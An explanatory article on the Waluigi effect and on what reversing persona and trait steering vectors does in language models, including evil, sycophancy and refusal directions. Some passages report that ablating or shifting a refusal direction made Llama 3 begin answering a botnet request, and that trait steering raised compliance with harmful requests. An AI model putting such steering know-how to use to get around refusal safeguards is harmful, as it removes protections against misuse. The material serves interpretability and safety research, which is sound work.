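# Reversing persona and trait steering vectors: what it shows about how close opposite characters are in language models

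## The claim that opposite characters lie close together

A large language model, a program that continues text one fragment at a time, can write in the voice of many different characters, which researchers call personas. Companies that build chatbots give their models further training so that they respond by default as a helpful, polite and honest assistant. The Waluigi effect is the claim that training a model to have a desirable property makes it easier to get the model to show the "exact opposite" of that property. Cleo Nardo set out this claim in March 2023 in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. The name comes from Nintendo's Mario games, where the good-natured Luigi has an evil counterpart called Waluigi. The term had reached the general press by May 2023 (Fortune, 2023).

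The claim seemed plausible partly because of the text that models learn from. Rules tend to appear where people break them, so talk of pink elephants is more likely on a forum with a banner forbidding it. In fiction, a hero's traits predict the villain's. Cruella de Vil, for example, is the opposite of the dog-loving couple in *101 Dalmatians* in almost every respect. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, also seemed to fit the claim. In early 2023 it turned rude or rebellious in some conversations, and Nardo knew of no case where it turned polite again, though a reader replied under the essay that it sometimes did.

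Nardo's remaining explanation is the most relevant here because it is already partly geometric. It represents a persona as a list of traits, each with a number for how strongly the persona has it. Nardo guesses that ChatGPT's list would include polite +0.8, politically liberal +0.4, racist −0.7 and deceitful −0.2. Nearly all the information in such a list is needed to define traits such as politeness and deceit, and the signs add very little. Once training has located the good persona (the luigi), a few sign changes are therefore enough to specify its opposite (the waluigi). In terms of Kolmogorov complexity K, the length of the shortest program that produces something, K(waluigi given luigi) is much smaller than K(waluigi).

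Nardo suspected that Kolmogorov complexity was not quite the right measure and preferred −log₂ P(persona), where P is the probability that the model itself gives to the persona. This change weakens the claim, because a model trained on much of the internet readily produces both polite and rude characters before assistant training. For ordinary traits, −log₂ P may therefore already be low, leaving little for assistant training to reduce.

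### Activations, directions and steering

A model splits text into tokens, fragments of roughly a word, and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, the activation vector, and every layer reads that vector and adds something to it. Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, writes the update in two stages. An attention component, which moves information between tokens, adds its output, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately, adds its own. Leaving out some rescaling:

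h′ = h + attention(h)
h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Each layer adds to the vector, so the vector is a running sum, which researchers call the residual stream. Anything an experimenter adds at one layer therefore reaches every later layer.

A list of numbers is also a point in a space with one dimension per number, so we can speak of directions in that space. The linear representation hypothesis holds that concepts correspond to such directions, and that moving the activations along one strengthens the concept. The idea predates chatbots; in earlier systems that gave each word a fixed vector, king − man + woman landed near queen. *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) lists sentiment, truthfulness and refusal among the behaviours that models encode along approximately linear directions. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) says the linearity may be only approximate or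 local, in which case a direction that works for a small step could fail for a large one. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) takes a similar approach to whole characters. Researchers instruct a model to play a character, record its activations as it responds, and use them to place that character in a "persona space".

Researchers usually compare two directions by their cosine similarity, a·b / (|a||b|), which depends only on the angle between them. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for exact opposites. It can also be used to detect a behaviour. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that a high cosine similarity between a behaviour's vector and the activations at a token predicts that the behaviour is present there.

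A vector that detects a trait can also be used to steer the model. An experimenter takes the trait's vector v, usually the difference between average activations with and without the trait, and replaces the activation h with h + αv while the model generates text. A positive α pushes the model towards the trait, and a negative α pushes it away, which is called negation. The larger α is in either direction, the stronger the push. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) adds αv at every token at layer 40, about halfway through the network, and uses a run with α = 0 as the control. In *Persona vectors* (2025), researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, extracted vectors for the character traits of evil, sycophancy (insincere flattery) and hallucination (making up facts), then added them to bring out a trait and subtracted them to suppress it.

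### From a reversed vector to a nearby villain

In mid-March 2023, about two weeks after Nardo wrote about sign changes, another LessWrong contributor applied vector arithmetic to characters, with the equation Super-Luigi = Luigi + (Luigi − Waluigi). *Waluigi Effect* (2023), the forum's reference entry on the subject, lists the equation among its related posts. If both personas have positions in a space of behaviours, the difference between them is a direction. Pushing a good model along it, away from Waluigi, should make the model better, and pushing it the other way should make it worse.

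People still interpret the negative of a persona vector as the opposite persona. In 2026, researchers built a vector from the difference between telling a model that a script would check its answer and telling it that a human would. A commenter on LessWrong suggested that the model associates human evaluation with honest, cooperative behavior, and that the negative of the human-evaluation vector is therefore "sort of the opposite persona vector", associated with misalignment.

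The most explicit version of this claim is in *Paper Review*, a newsletter essay about emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can appear after developers fine-tune a model on examples of one narrow kind of bad behaviour. The essay describes Luigi with a list of scores from −1 to +1: 0.7 for being good, −0.8 for being brave, 0.9 for liking green and 0.999 for his moustache. Multiplying every score by −1 produces Waluigi "basically for free". The essay suggests that it might be easier for a model to flip its whole personality than to become a Luigi who lies but is otherwise unchanged. It acknowledges in a footnote that real models have no single number for moustache quality and spread each trait over many numbers.

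Spelled out, the inference runs:

1. A trait such as honesty corresponds to a direction in the model's activations.
2. Reversing that direction gives the opposite trait.
3. The good persona and its inversion therefore share an axis, one at each end.
4. Personas that share an axis are close neighbours.
5. So it takes little to move a model from one to the other.

The claim starts from the linear representation hypothesis, which is a reasonable approximation. It is less certain that traits can be reversed. Every vector has a negative, but only experiments can show whether adding it makes a model behave in the opposite way or just removes the trait. In the comments under Nardo's essay, one reader described a small trained agent that became incompetent when one of its inputs moved far from its training values, and offered this as a step towards a waluigi. Another replied that incompetence is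 not the opposite of competence. If skilled good behaviour is +Y, incompetence is 0, and a real waluigi, skilled and hostile, would be −Y. Similarly, a model with its honesty subtracted might lie, or it might only ramble.

The larger problem is in the last three lines, which contain three separate conclusions: the two personas share an axis, the distance between them is short, and one is easy to reach from the other. People often treat evidence for the first conclusion as evidence for all three.

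Two personas share an axis if a single line runs through both, but they can still be far apart on that line. The Earth's poles share an axis, and no two places are farther apart in latitude. Similarly, v and −v are each |v| from their midpoint and 2|v| from each other, which is the greatest possible distance between two points at that radius. Changing a vector's sign moves it this full distance, even though the change takes only one symbol to write.

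*Paper Review* represents Luigi with four numbers, including a goodness score of +0.7. Changing only that score to −0.7 gives an evil Luigi who keeps his moustache and lies 1.4 from the original by ordinary straight-line distance. Reversing all four signs gives Waluigi, who is much farther away, at about 3.4, while a blank character with zeros throughout is at half that distance. Opposites can be close in the sense that a cruel nurse and a kind nurse share nearly everything except the cruelty. But that closeness comes from the traits that stay fixed, and a complete inversion keeps none of them. Whether real personas are near each other depends on the distance measure and on how far away all the other personas are. An inverted assistant is hardly close to the default one if a pirate or a bored clerk is at least as close.

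A persona is accessible when it takes little prompting, training or intervention to make a model enact it. Distance in activation space does not determine this. A short instruction may move a model's activations a long way, and training may have made a nearby persona very hard to prompt. Nardo's argument from sign changes is about accessibility, since it concerns how much more someone has to specify once the good persona is in place. The argument could hold even if the two personas are far apart in activation space, and finding a tidy axis there does little to confirm it.

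### A claim about change

Nardo's definition also compares two points in time. The claim is that eliciting the opposite of a good property takes less effort after training for the property than it did before. Subtracting a vector from the activations of one finished chat model shows, at best, something about the effort needed after training. LessWrong's reference entry, which Steven Byrnes edited, omits the comparison and defines the effect as the ease with which a prompt can switch a model to a "diametrically-opposite personality". An experiment on a finished model could support that weaker claim but not Nardo's, because an axis from kindness to cruelty may well exist in a model that has only learned to continue internet text. If it does, finding the same axis in the finished assistant shows nothing about what the assistant training did.

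One reader of Nardo's essay proposed testing whether a model shows more Waluigi-like behaviour after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) than before it. In RLHF, people score a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards answers that score well. Another reader pointed out that more capable models respond better to strange prompts of every kind, so they may be easier to push into an inverted persona simply because they are more capable. A fair test would therefore also measure how easily the model takes on unrelated personas, and check whether the inverted persona becomes easier to produce by a larger margin.

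A conjecture in the comments may explain why training would have this effect. Suppose a circuit in the network depends on some internal quantity X that is always positive during training. Positive X produces good behaviour, so training strengthens the circuit. X is never negative during training, so nothing corrects what the circuit would do in that case. A prompt that made X negative might then cause bad behaviour through a connection that training for good behaviour had strengthened. A sceptical reader doubted that a model's inclination towards the opposite behaviour could grow without any training signal from cases of it. The conjecture offers a possible answer, since both behaviours would depend on the same weights, but it requires such a circuit to exist in a real chat model, and its proposer had not found one.

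There is a more formal attempt. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, treat a model's output probabilities as a blend of personas, P(o) ∝ ∏ Pᵢ(o)^βᵢ, in which the weights βᵢ sum to one. A persona counts as opposed to Luigi if it tends to favour the outputs that Luigi disfavours. Now raise Luigi's weight by δ while keeping the model's overall behaviour within a small distance ε of where it was. Something has to offset Luigi's pull, and the theorem puts a lower bound on the offset. Writing v for Luigi's profile of preferences and r for a small error term:

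weight gained by opposed personas + weight lost by allied personas ≥ δ|v|² − (ε + |r|)|v|

Each gain or loss on the left counts in proportion to how strongly that persona agrees or disagrees with Luigi. Lee and colleagues stress the case in which Waluigi is the only opposed persona and no allied persona loses weight, so Waluigi must gain. But the weights sum to one, so if Luigi and Waluigi both gain, some other persona must lose weight, and in this case all the others are allies. The two conditions therefore cannot both hold when ε is small. The result shows only that either an opposed persona gains weight or an allied one loses it. A model can satisfy this without any waluigi, for example when Luigi displaces another persona that is just as kind.

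The bound also becomes uninformative when training can change the model's behaviour a lot, because a large ε makes the right-hand side negative. Lee and colleagues present the result as a theoretical baseline and use "Luigi" and "Waluigi" as heuristic names for components that need not match any persona or circuit inside a trained model. The theorem is relevant in that it concerns a difference between the model before and after training, but its components are probability distributions over outputs, so a trait vector from the residual stream is not one of them.

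## How a trait vector is made and what reversing its sign does

A trait vector is the average activation with the trait minus the average activation without it, so its negative depends on what researchers use as examples without the trait. This is easy to forget because the vector is usually named only after the trait, such as "evil" or "sycophancy".

### From prompts to a vector

In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used the method from Anthropic's *Persona vectors* to make vectors for ten personality traits, including calm, nervous, outgoing and careless. A language model reads a description of the trait and writes five pairs of system prompts, the instructions a chat model receives before a conversation. In each pair, one prompt tells the model to show the trait and the other tells it to suppress the trait. The same language model also writes forty questions that could bring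 out the trait, and a rubric for scoring answers from 0 to 100. The model under study then answers half of the questions under both kinds of prompt, and the researchers keep the other half for testing.

While the model writes its answers, the researchers record its residual stream. For each response x they average the activations at layer ℓ over all the response tokens, which gives a single vector h_ℓ(x). Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, write the remaining step as

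v_ℓ = (1/|D⁺|) Σ_{x in D⁺} h_ℓ(x) − (1/|D⁻|) Σ_{x in D⁻} h_ℓ(x)

where D⁺ is the set of responses that express the trait and D⁻ the set that does not. Writing μ₊ and μ₋ for the two averages, this is v = μ₊ − μ₋. There is one such vector for every layer, and researchers usually steer with h + αv at the layer where it works best.

A trait vector can't be computed if either set of examples is empty. Zeng and colleagues tried to extract an "evil" vector from gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, but the model refused to write the positive examples when its system prompt contained the word "evil". Without μ₊, they could compute neither v nor −v, so they had to use a vector from a fine-tuned variant of the model.

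Averaging cancels whatever the two sets have in common, but it keeps every consistent difference between them, including unintended ones. If a model's cruel answers also tend to be short, v partly encodes brevity, and subtracting v will make answers longer as well as kinder. To limit this, *Persona Non Grata* (2026) uses 200 pairs of sentences matched for length, topic and grammatical structure.

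A trait vector also depends on which tokens it is computed from. *Persona Non Grata* uses only the last token of each sentence, while Feng and colleagues use whole responses. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) compares vectors averaged over answers with directions taken from the boundary where the answer begins. Removing the boundary direction from an answer-based vector made steering much less reliable, so much of that vector's effect came from a component already present at the boundary. A model therefore has several evil vectors, and reversing them need not have the same effect.

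### Earlier versions of the method

The method developed from simpler ones such as activation addition, which uses a single pair of prompts. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) ran a model on "Love" and on "Hate", subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations, and added a multiple of the difference while the model processed other text. With this vector added, the model continued "I hate you because" with a declaration of love.

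Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, used more examples and usually a different calculation. They took differences between paired activations and applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the line along which a set of points varies most. PCA does not determine which direction along that line is, say, the truthful one, so the two directions are interchangeable until someone chooses the sign. Zou and colleagues chose it afterwards with labelled examples, using 25 in one of their truthfulness experiments.

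Contrastive activation addition returned to subtraction, with many more pairs. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) used two-option multiple-choice questions, with one option showing a behaviour and the other its opposite. Both prompts in a pair contain the same question and differ only in the answer letter at the end. They averaged the difference in activations at that letter over hundreds of pairs to get the vector, then added it with positive or negative multipliers. Software now automates most of this. With the *Dialz* toolkit (Siddique, Turner and Espinosa-Anke, 2025), a user can supply two phrases such as "filled with love" and "filled with hate", and the program inserts them into an instruction to act that way and computes the vector by PCA or mean difference.

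### What subtraction returns

Suppose that activations had only three dimensions, and that responses with a trait averaged μ₊ = (4, 1, 3) while responses without it averaged μ₋ = (1, 1, 1). Then

v = (4, 1, 3) − (1, 1, 1) = (3, 0, 2).

If a model showing the trait has activations at (4, 1, 3), subtracting v gives (1, 1, 1), the average of the non-trait responses. The same holds for any other numbers, because μ₊ − (μ₊ − μ₋) = μ₋. If a flattering model stops flattering when researchers subtract its sycophancy vector, they have moved it back to a state they already recorded under a different prompt. This result is useful because it shows that a shift in activations can have the same effect as an instruction, but the experimenters set the end state themselves when they chose the non-trait responses.

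Most chat models are not flattering or evil, so a default assistant may already be near the non-trait average, (1, 1, 1). Subtracting v from there gives (−2, 1, −1), which is as far from that average as the trait average is, but in the opposite direction. No example was at that point. The model might show the opposite of the trait there, behave much as before, or write nonsense, and the formula doesn't predict which. Real examples scatter around their averages, so a small negative α may keep the activations among them, but a large one moves them outside the range of the examples.

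People describe two quite different experiments in the same words. Subtracting a trait vector from a model that has the trait is mostly a check that the vector works, while subtracting it from a model that lacks the trait could reveal something about opposites.

Researchers sometimes assume that opposite traits have opposite vectors. *Persona Non Grata* creates its low-conscientiousness vector by multiplying the high-conscientiousness vector by −1. This is reasonable as engineering, since the negative sentences in the contrast set did show low conscientiousness. But the two vectors have a cosine similarity of −1 by construction, so that number is not a finding about personality in language models.

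*Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) considers a model steered by one persona vector plus a multiple λ of another, h + vᵢ + λvⱼ. Its theorem on persona negation gives conditions under which a negative λ suppresses trait j while leaving trait i in place. The theorem does not show that the model acquires the opposite of trait j, as the word "negation" might suggest. If trait j is nervousness, for example, the result holds whether the model becomes serene or simply ordinary.

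### What fills the negative set

A reversed trait vector points towards whatever went into D⁻, and researchers fill that set in different ways. Turner and colleagues describe the negative prompt as the opposite of the desired property and give "hate or indifference" as examples for love. A "love vector" could therefore be love minus hate, which points towards hatred when reversed, or love minus indifference, which points towards not caring much when reversed.

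They also made a vector for weddings by contrasting the word with an essentially blank prompt. Adding the vector raised the probability of wedding-related words, while the words whose probability fell most had no obvious theme. This is to be expected, since weddings have no opposite and the negative prompt did not supply one.

For bad traits, the negative set often contains ordinary good behaviour. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) follows the *Persona vectors* method for sycophancy and hallucination, with a negative system prompt that encourages the model to be helpful. The sycophancy vector therefore points roughly from the default assistant to a sycophantic one. Subtracting it restores helpfulness in a sycophantic model, but moves the default assistant past helpfulness, toward behaviour that the contrast set has no examples of.

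Reversing a trait vector can have a mild result, as an example from Panickssery and colleagues shows. They asked Llama 2 about eating only dessert at every meal. With the sycophancy vector added, the model replied that it was a great idea. With the vector subtracted, it replied that it understood the enthusiasm but could not recommend the diet, and mentioned sugar and calories. An unsteered assistant might well have given much the same answer. Subtraction did not produce a flatterer's opposite here, if that means someone who insults people or contradicts them for the sake of it.

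The sign convention matters for the Waluigi effect because adding an evil vector, μ_evil − μ_helpful, produces the evil persona, while reaching that persona by subtraction requires a vector for goodness. If the goodness vector's negative set, D⁻, contained evil responses, subtracting the vector from a good model moves it back toward those responses, by the arithmetic above. If D⁻ contained bland or blank responses and subtraction still produced an actively malicious character, the result would be surprising and much better evidence that a good persona brings its opposite with it. Few demonstrations of "reversing the good vector" are informative unless one knows which kind of response D⁻ contained.

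### The three-point test

Two averages are not enough to show that two characters are opposites. They determine a line, but on any line each end is opposite the other. What is missing is a third point, a neutral default μ₀ from which to measure both poles:

a = μ_good − μ₀
b = μ_evil − μ₀

If good and evil are exact opposites, a and b point in opposite directions and their cosine similarity is −1. If becoming good and becoming evil are unrelated changes, the cosine is near 0. It could be positive if both characters differ from the default in the same way, such as by being more dramatic.

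The usual trait vector does not distinguish these cases, because the neutral point cancels out of it:

μ_good − μ_evil = (μ₀ + a) − (μ₀ + b) = a − b.

In a two-dimensional example, the neutral default is at the origin, the good state is a = (2, 0) and the evil state is b = (0, 2). Relative to the default, the two states are at right angles rather than opposite. The trait vector is a − b = (2, −2), and subtracting it from the good state gives (2, 0) − (2, −2) = (0, 2), which is exactly the evil state. The flip would succeed for any a and b, whether or not they are opposites, since a − (a − b) = b.

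The experiment is more informative when it starts from the neutral default. If the poles were antipodal, at (2, 0) and (−2, 0), the trait vector would be (4, 0), and subtracting half of it from the default would give the evil pole. In the orthogonal case, subtracting half of (2, −2) from the default gives (−1, 1). That point has some of the evil component and a negative amount of the good one, a combination found in neither set of examples. No other multiple of the vector gets closer to the evil pole at (0, 2), which is still about 1.4 away, the same as its distance from the midpoint between the two poles.

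The neutral point, μ₀, has to come from its own measurements. Centring the good and evil groups on their common mean instead places μ₀ at the midpoint of their averages. Measured from that midpoint, any two distinct averages always point in exactly opposite directions, with a cosine of −1, so this method makes every pair of traits look like perfect opposites. In the orthogonal example, the midpoint is (1, 1), and the poles measured from it are (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

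Nor does it work to measure from the zero vector, although this is the default in a lot of steering arithmetic. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, point out that typical activations are often far from zero, and that the typical level of a behaviour in a network is not "none". They therefore describe an activation by its displacement from a chosen reference point v₀, with the amount of a behaviour given by

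α = r·(h − v₀) / |r|²

where r is the direction for the behaviour. The reference point fixes what counts as zero. For a persona it could be the average over responses with no system prompt, or over responses from many unrelated characters, and it would be sensible to try more than one.

An assistant's default may already be at one of the poles. Zeng and colleagues found that both models they studied strongly expressed traits such as empathy and trustworthiness without any steering. In that case a is short and its direction may be mostly noise, so a measured angle between a and b would mean little. The neutral point might have to come from a model before its assistant training, or from a broad mix of personas.

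Feng and colleagues extracted each pole separately, which is better than copying a vector and changing its sign, and it lets researchers measure cosines between poles. The method still falls short of the three-point test because each vector is measured against its own set of responses in which the model was told to suppress the trait. A model told to suppress calm may well act nervous. If it does, the calm vector is approximately μ_calm − μ_nervous, the nervous vector is approximately the reverse, and their cosine is strongly negative wherever the neutral default is.

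### Subtracting, ablating and reflecting

"Reversing" a trait can mean several operations with different results. Let c = (h·v)/(v·v), the amount of v that an activation h contains. Subtraction removes a fixed amount of v, whatever c is. Ablation removes the amount present, which makes c zero. Reflection removes twice that amount, which turns c into −c. The table applies these operations to the first toy example, with v = (3, 0, 2). Its last row shows ablation relative to the non-trait average, as Marshall and colleagues recommend, where c₋ is the amount of v in μ₋.

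| Operation | New activation | From the trait state (4, 1, 3) | From the default (1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | h − v | (1, 1, 1) | (−2, 1, −1) |
| Ablation | h − cv | (−0.15, 1, 0.23) | (−0.15, 1, 0.23) |
| Reflection | h − 2cv | (−4.31, 1, −2.54) | (−1.31, 1, −0.54) |
| Ablation to the non-trait average | h − cv + c₋v | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |

Here, negation means only subtraction. Subtraction shifts every activation by the same amount, so its effect depends on how much of the trait the model was showing, and it pushes a model without the trait past neutral. Ablation moves models with and without the trait to the same point along the vector, so it could never overshoot into an inverted persona. Reflection moves the activations with the most of the trait furthest to the opposite side.

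In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) treat adding a direction as a test of whether it is sufficient to induce a behaviour, and ablating it as a test of whether it is necessary. Inducing the behaviour by adding a direction does not establish that a single direction controls it. Neither test shows whether the behaviour has an opposite. A model might need a direction in order to refuse requests, and refuse everything when the direction is strong, even if there is no "anti-refusal" beyond plain compliance.

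Ordinary ablation sets the component along v to zero, but the resulting point, (−0.15, 1, 0.23) in the table, is not the average of anything. When Marshall and colleagues ablated the refusal direction this way in one recurrent language model, it wrote strings of digits and punctuation, but it wrote fluent text when they set the same component to its average for non-refusals. They then add αr, where r is the refusal average minus the non-refusal average, so that α = 0 gives the typical level for non-refusal and α = 1 the typical level for refusal. On Llama 3 8B, α = 1 made the model refuse even to give career advice, and α = 0 made it start answering a request for a botnet. Both settings correspond to measured states, so the method doesn't depend on how the model behaves outside that range.

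Pham and Nguyen (2024) provide some direct evidence on reflection in *Householder Pseudo-Rotation*. They observed that activations within a layer tend to have roughly the same length. Adding a large vector changes that length and can lead to gibberish, whereas reflecting an activation preserves it. At each layer, they trained a classifier that uses a flat boundary through the origin to separate the activations of truthful and untruthful answers. When the classifier labels an activation untruthful, their method reflects it across the boundary, and a second small network then adjusts the angle.

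If truth and falsehood were mirror images, reflection alone should produce most of the improvement. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the full method raised the accuracy of Llama 2 7B on single-answer questions from 29.6% to 51.8%. Without the angle adjustment, it reached only 30.1%, which is within the margin of error of the unedited model's score. On Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, reflection alone scored slightly below the unedited models. Reflecting an untruthful activation, at least across this boundary, evidently did not make it truthful. This evidence is limited because reflection barely moves an activation that lies close to the boundary, and because the boundary had to pass through the origin, an assumption that Marshall and colleagues criticise.

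### One-pole and two-pole vectors

*Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues, 2026) calls μ₊ − μ₋ a *unipolar* vector. It comes from examples of both poles but pushes the model towards only one of them. A *bipolar* method, in the paper's sense, pushes towards the whole subject, such as having some sentiment, whether positive or negative.

Their own tool is a matrix called a conceptor. They pool activations from positive and negative sentences and find the main directions of the pooled data. The conceptor multiplies an activation's component along each direction by σ/(σ + γ⁻²), where σ is the strength of that direction in the data and γ is a setting. This leaves strong directions almost unchanged and shrinks weak ones. A conceptor filters activations, so it has no sign to reverse.

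They checked how much of the usual vector μ₊ − μ₋ lies within the ten strongest directions of the data. For sentiment in two Gemma models, those directions captured at least 95% of the vector when the data were pooled, but only about 10% when they came from positive or negative sentences alone. The gap was smaller for political leaning and for a Qwen model. Much of the gap comes from pooling, since only a set that contains both poles can vary along the line between them, whether the poles are orthogonal or antipodal. But the 10% figure suggests that someone who had only the positive sentences and reversed their main directions would mostly miss the way to the negative ones. That is mild evidence against the idea that you can describe one pole by reversing a description of the other, though sentences are very different from personas.

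Reversing the standard vector did work in their experiments. On Gemma-2-2B, the vector towards positive sentiment strengthened the intended sentiment on 64% of positive prompts and 16% of negative ones, while the reversed vector did so on 21% of positive prompts and 72% of negative ones. This flip is expected from the algebra, since the contrast set included both poles.

The two-pole version of a steering vector is more useful for the question of opposites, although Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues introduce it only as a baseline. It subtracts the average of random, concept-neutral sentences from the average over both poles. In the notation of the three-point test, with equally many examples of each pole, this is

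(μ_good + μ_evil)/2 − μ₀ = (a + b)/2.

If the poles are antipodal and equally far from neutral, a and b cancel and this vector is zero. With the orthogonal poles (2, 0) and (0, 2), it is (1, 1), the part that good and evil have in common. Its length relative to a and b is therefore a simple measure of how far two characters are from being opposites. In practice the vector steered rather weakly, which would be consistent with it being short, but long vectors can steer badly too. Additive vectors also produced repetitive or incoherent output more often. This happened in 30% of configurations with the two-pole vector, compared with 13% with the gentler form of conceptor steering, which mixes the filtered activation with the original.

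### Symmetry as a training objective

The vectors so far come from averages or PCA, and whether their effects are symmetric is at least partly an open question. Clark (2026), in *AntiPaSTO* (Anti-Parallel Subspace Training for Ordered steering), addresses this by training for symmetry. The method learns a small adjustment to a model's weights, controlled by a dial α, aiming for α = +1 and α = −1 to have opposite effects on honesty.

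Training uses 800 pairs of prompts that differ in one word, "honest" or "dishonest", and stop before the model answers. Let d be the difference between the two prompts' activations without any adjustment. Turning the dial to +1 changes this difference by δ₊, and turning it to −1 changes it by δ₋. The main part of the training loss is

cos(δ₊, d) × cos(δ₋, d)

multiplied by a factor that rewards changes confined to a relevant subspace. Training makes the loss as low as possible, and the product is lowest when one change points along d and the other points against it. A further constraint requires the model's preference between the two answers to move to opposite sides of its starting value at the two settings. The adjustment itself rotates the inputs to certain layers, and the rotation at −α is by design the inverse of the rotation at α. Which end means honesty depends on the random seed,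 so Clark works that out afterwards on a small validation set.

When a model adjusted in this way answers honestly at one setting and dishonestly at the opposite one, that shows the training worked, not that honesty and dishonesty were opposite directions in the model beforehand. If anything, the comparison with untrained vectors suggests that two-way control has to be trained. On moral dilemmas that pit honesty against other values, an ordinary arithmetic vector changed none of Gemma-3-1B's answers, while the trained adjustment changed about 30% of them in the intended direction. The test covered only one small model and one value, so it is weak grounds for generalising.

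The results where symmetry failed despite the training are more informative. In an OLMo-3-7B run that Clark picked out as a clean example, steering moved the honesty score from 0.0 to +0.6 in one direction but only to −0.2 in the other. Steering against learned behaviour also tended to make the text incoherent sooner. Clark attributes most of the asymmetry to where training happened to start, rather than to a stable resistance to dishonesty, because over 500 runs only 8% of questions were lopsided in a consistent direction across random seeds. Qwen3 models were an exception, with a consistent overall bias that made them easier to steer towards dishonesty. The training objective is the same for both directions, so that bias must come from somewhere else, and Clark tentatively suggests the mix of data on which the models were trained.

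## What models do when a trait vector is subtracted

Subtracting a trait vector usually weakens the trait. It is harder to tell whether subtraction also brings out the opposite trait, because most experiments score only the trait the vector is named for. A model that scores lower on calm might sound panicked or just a little less soothing. The starting point also matters. Some researchers subtract a vector from the default assistant, and others from a model that already shows the trait.

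### Personality traits

Feng and colleagues tested subtraction on all ten of their personality traits, which are the two poles of each of the Big Five dimensions that psychologists commonly use to describe personality. They steered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight chat model from Alibaba, while it answered questions held back for testing. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini then scored from 0 to 100 how strongly the answers showed the named trait. The table gives the scores for four values of the steering coefficient α, with opposite poles next to each other.

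| Trait | α = −1 | α = 0 | α = +1 | α = +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 54.8 | 96.1 | 96.6 | 95.5 |
| Nervous | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Compassionate | 71.8 | 90.8 | 95.9 | 97.1 |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |
| Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
| Careless | 0.7 | 2.8 | 83.8 | 96.2 |
| Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Solitary | 9.2 | 30.5 | 46.3 | 62.4 |
| Inventive | 42.3 | 63.3 | 88.4 | 96.1 |
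| Consistent | 27.2 | 51.1 | 69.2 | 79.5 |

Subtraction lowered all ten scores, and the size of the drop depended partly on the starting score. Calm fell from 96.1 to 54.8 and compassionate from 90.8 to 71.8, while careless started at only 2.8 and fell to 0.7.

The scores seem to measure the named traits reliably. Judge models from Anthropic and Google gave nearly the same numbers, and on a sample of 200 responses, GPT-4.1-mini's ratings had an average correlation of 0.91 with those of three human experts. But a score of zero means that the trait is absent, not that its opposite is present. A cruel answer could score zero for compassion, and so could a correct but rather dry list of instructions. The table has no nervousness score for the model with calm subtracted and no self-interest score for the model with compassion subtracted, so it can't show whether either model flipped to the opposite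 trait. Taken at face value, a score of 71.8 means the model is still quite compassionate.

Subtracting the dependable vector evidently had a milder effect than adding the careless one, even though the cosines between opposite poles are strongly negative. Adding one step of the careless vector raised carelessness from 2.8 to 83.8, but subtracting one step of the dependable vector left dependability at 68.9. This comparison is indirect, and the gap could also arise if the dependable vector is much shorter than the careless one, because subtracting it would then be a smaller push.

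Calm also falls less than we would expect from simple arithmetic. The prompts that suppress the trait "consistent" tell the model to prefer novel and unconventional methods and avoid established ones, so the negative examples show the opposite trait. If the prompts for calm follow the same pattern, subtracting the calm vector from a model that is already calm should give something close to the nervous average, but the score of 54.8 is only about halfway down the scale. One likely reason is that a prompt changes the activations at every layer, while the researchers added the vector at only one. They did not try α = −2, which might have been more informative, since the model became thoroughly nervous only when the nervous vector had a coefficient of 2.

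Extraversion gives better evidence of a real reversal. Feng and colleagues turned the BFI-44, a 44-item Big Five questionnaire, into scenarios that could reveal behaviour at either end of a dimension. Adding the outgoing vector and subtracting the solitary one raised extraversion more than adding the outgoing vector alone, so subtracting "solitary" made the model more outgoing, at least when the outgoing vector was also added. The default model was in the middle of this dimension, at 45.4 for outgoing and 30.5 for solitary, so it could move either way. But the traits most relevant to the Waluigi effect, such as compassion and dependability, start near the top of their scales.

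Self-interest barely changed in either direction. Adding its vector at double strength raised the score only to 20.8, and subtracting compassion did not remove much compassion. Feng and colleagues attribute this resistance to safety training, but they did not compare the model with a version from before that training. They also define self-interest fairly mildly, as being competitive, sceptical, direct and focused on personal goals. On Meta's Llama-3-8B, steering with their vector for the same pole, this time labelled "antagonistic", scored 4.75 out of 5 on a different benchmark. The model, questions, judge and label all changed between the two tests, so the resistance in Qwen may be peculiar to that model or to how the researchers described the trait.

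The choice of layer also matters a great deal. With α = 1, the careless vector produced a score of 84.4 at layer 20 but at most 17.5 at the four other layers tested. A weak result from subtraction at one layer is therefore poor evidence that the model can't produce the opposite behaviour.

Producing one undesirable trait in the model only slightly increased its compliance with harmful requests. Feng and colleagues tested this with requests from AdvBench, a standard set for testing refusals. The default model complied with 25.3% of them. Adding carelessness raised this to 29.1%, while adding self-interest raised it only to 25.9%. The largest increase, to 29.8%, came from inventiveness, which most people would consider a good trait.

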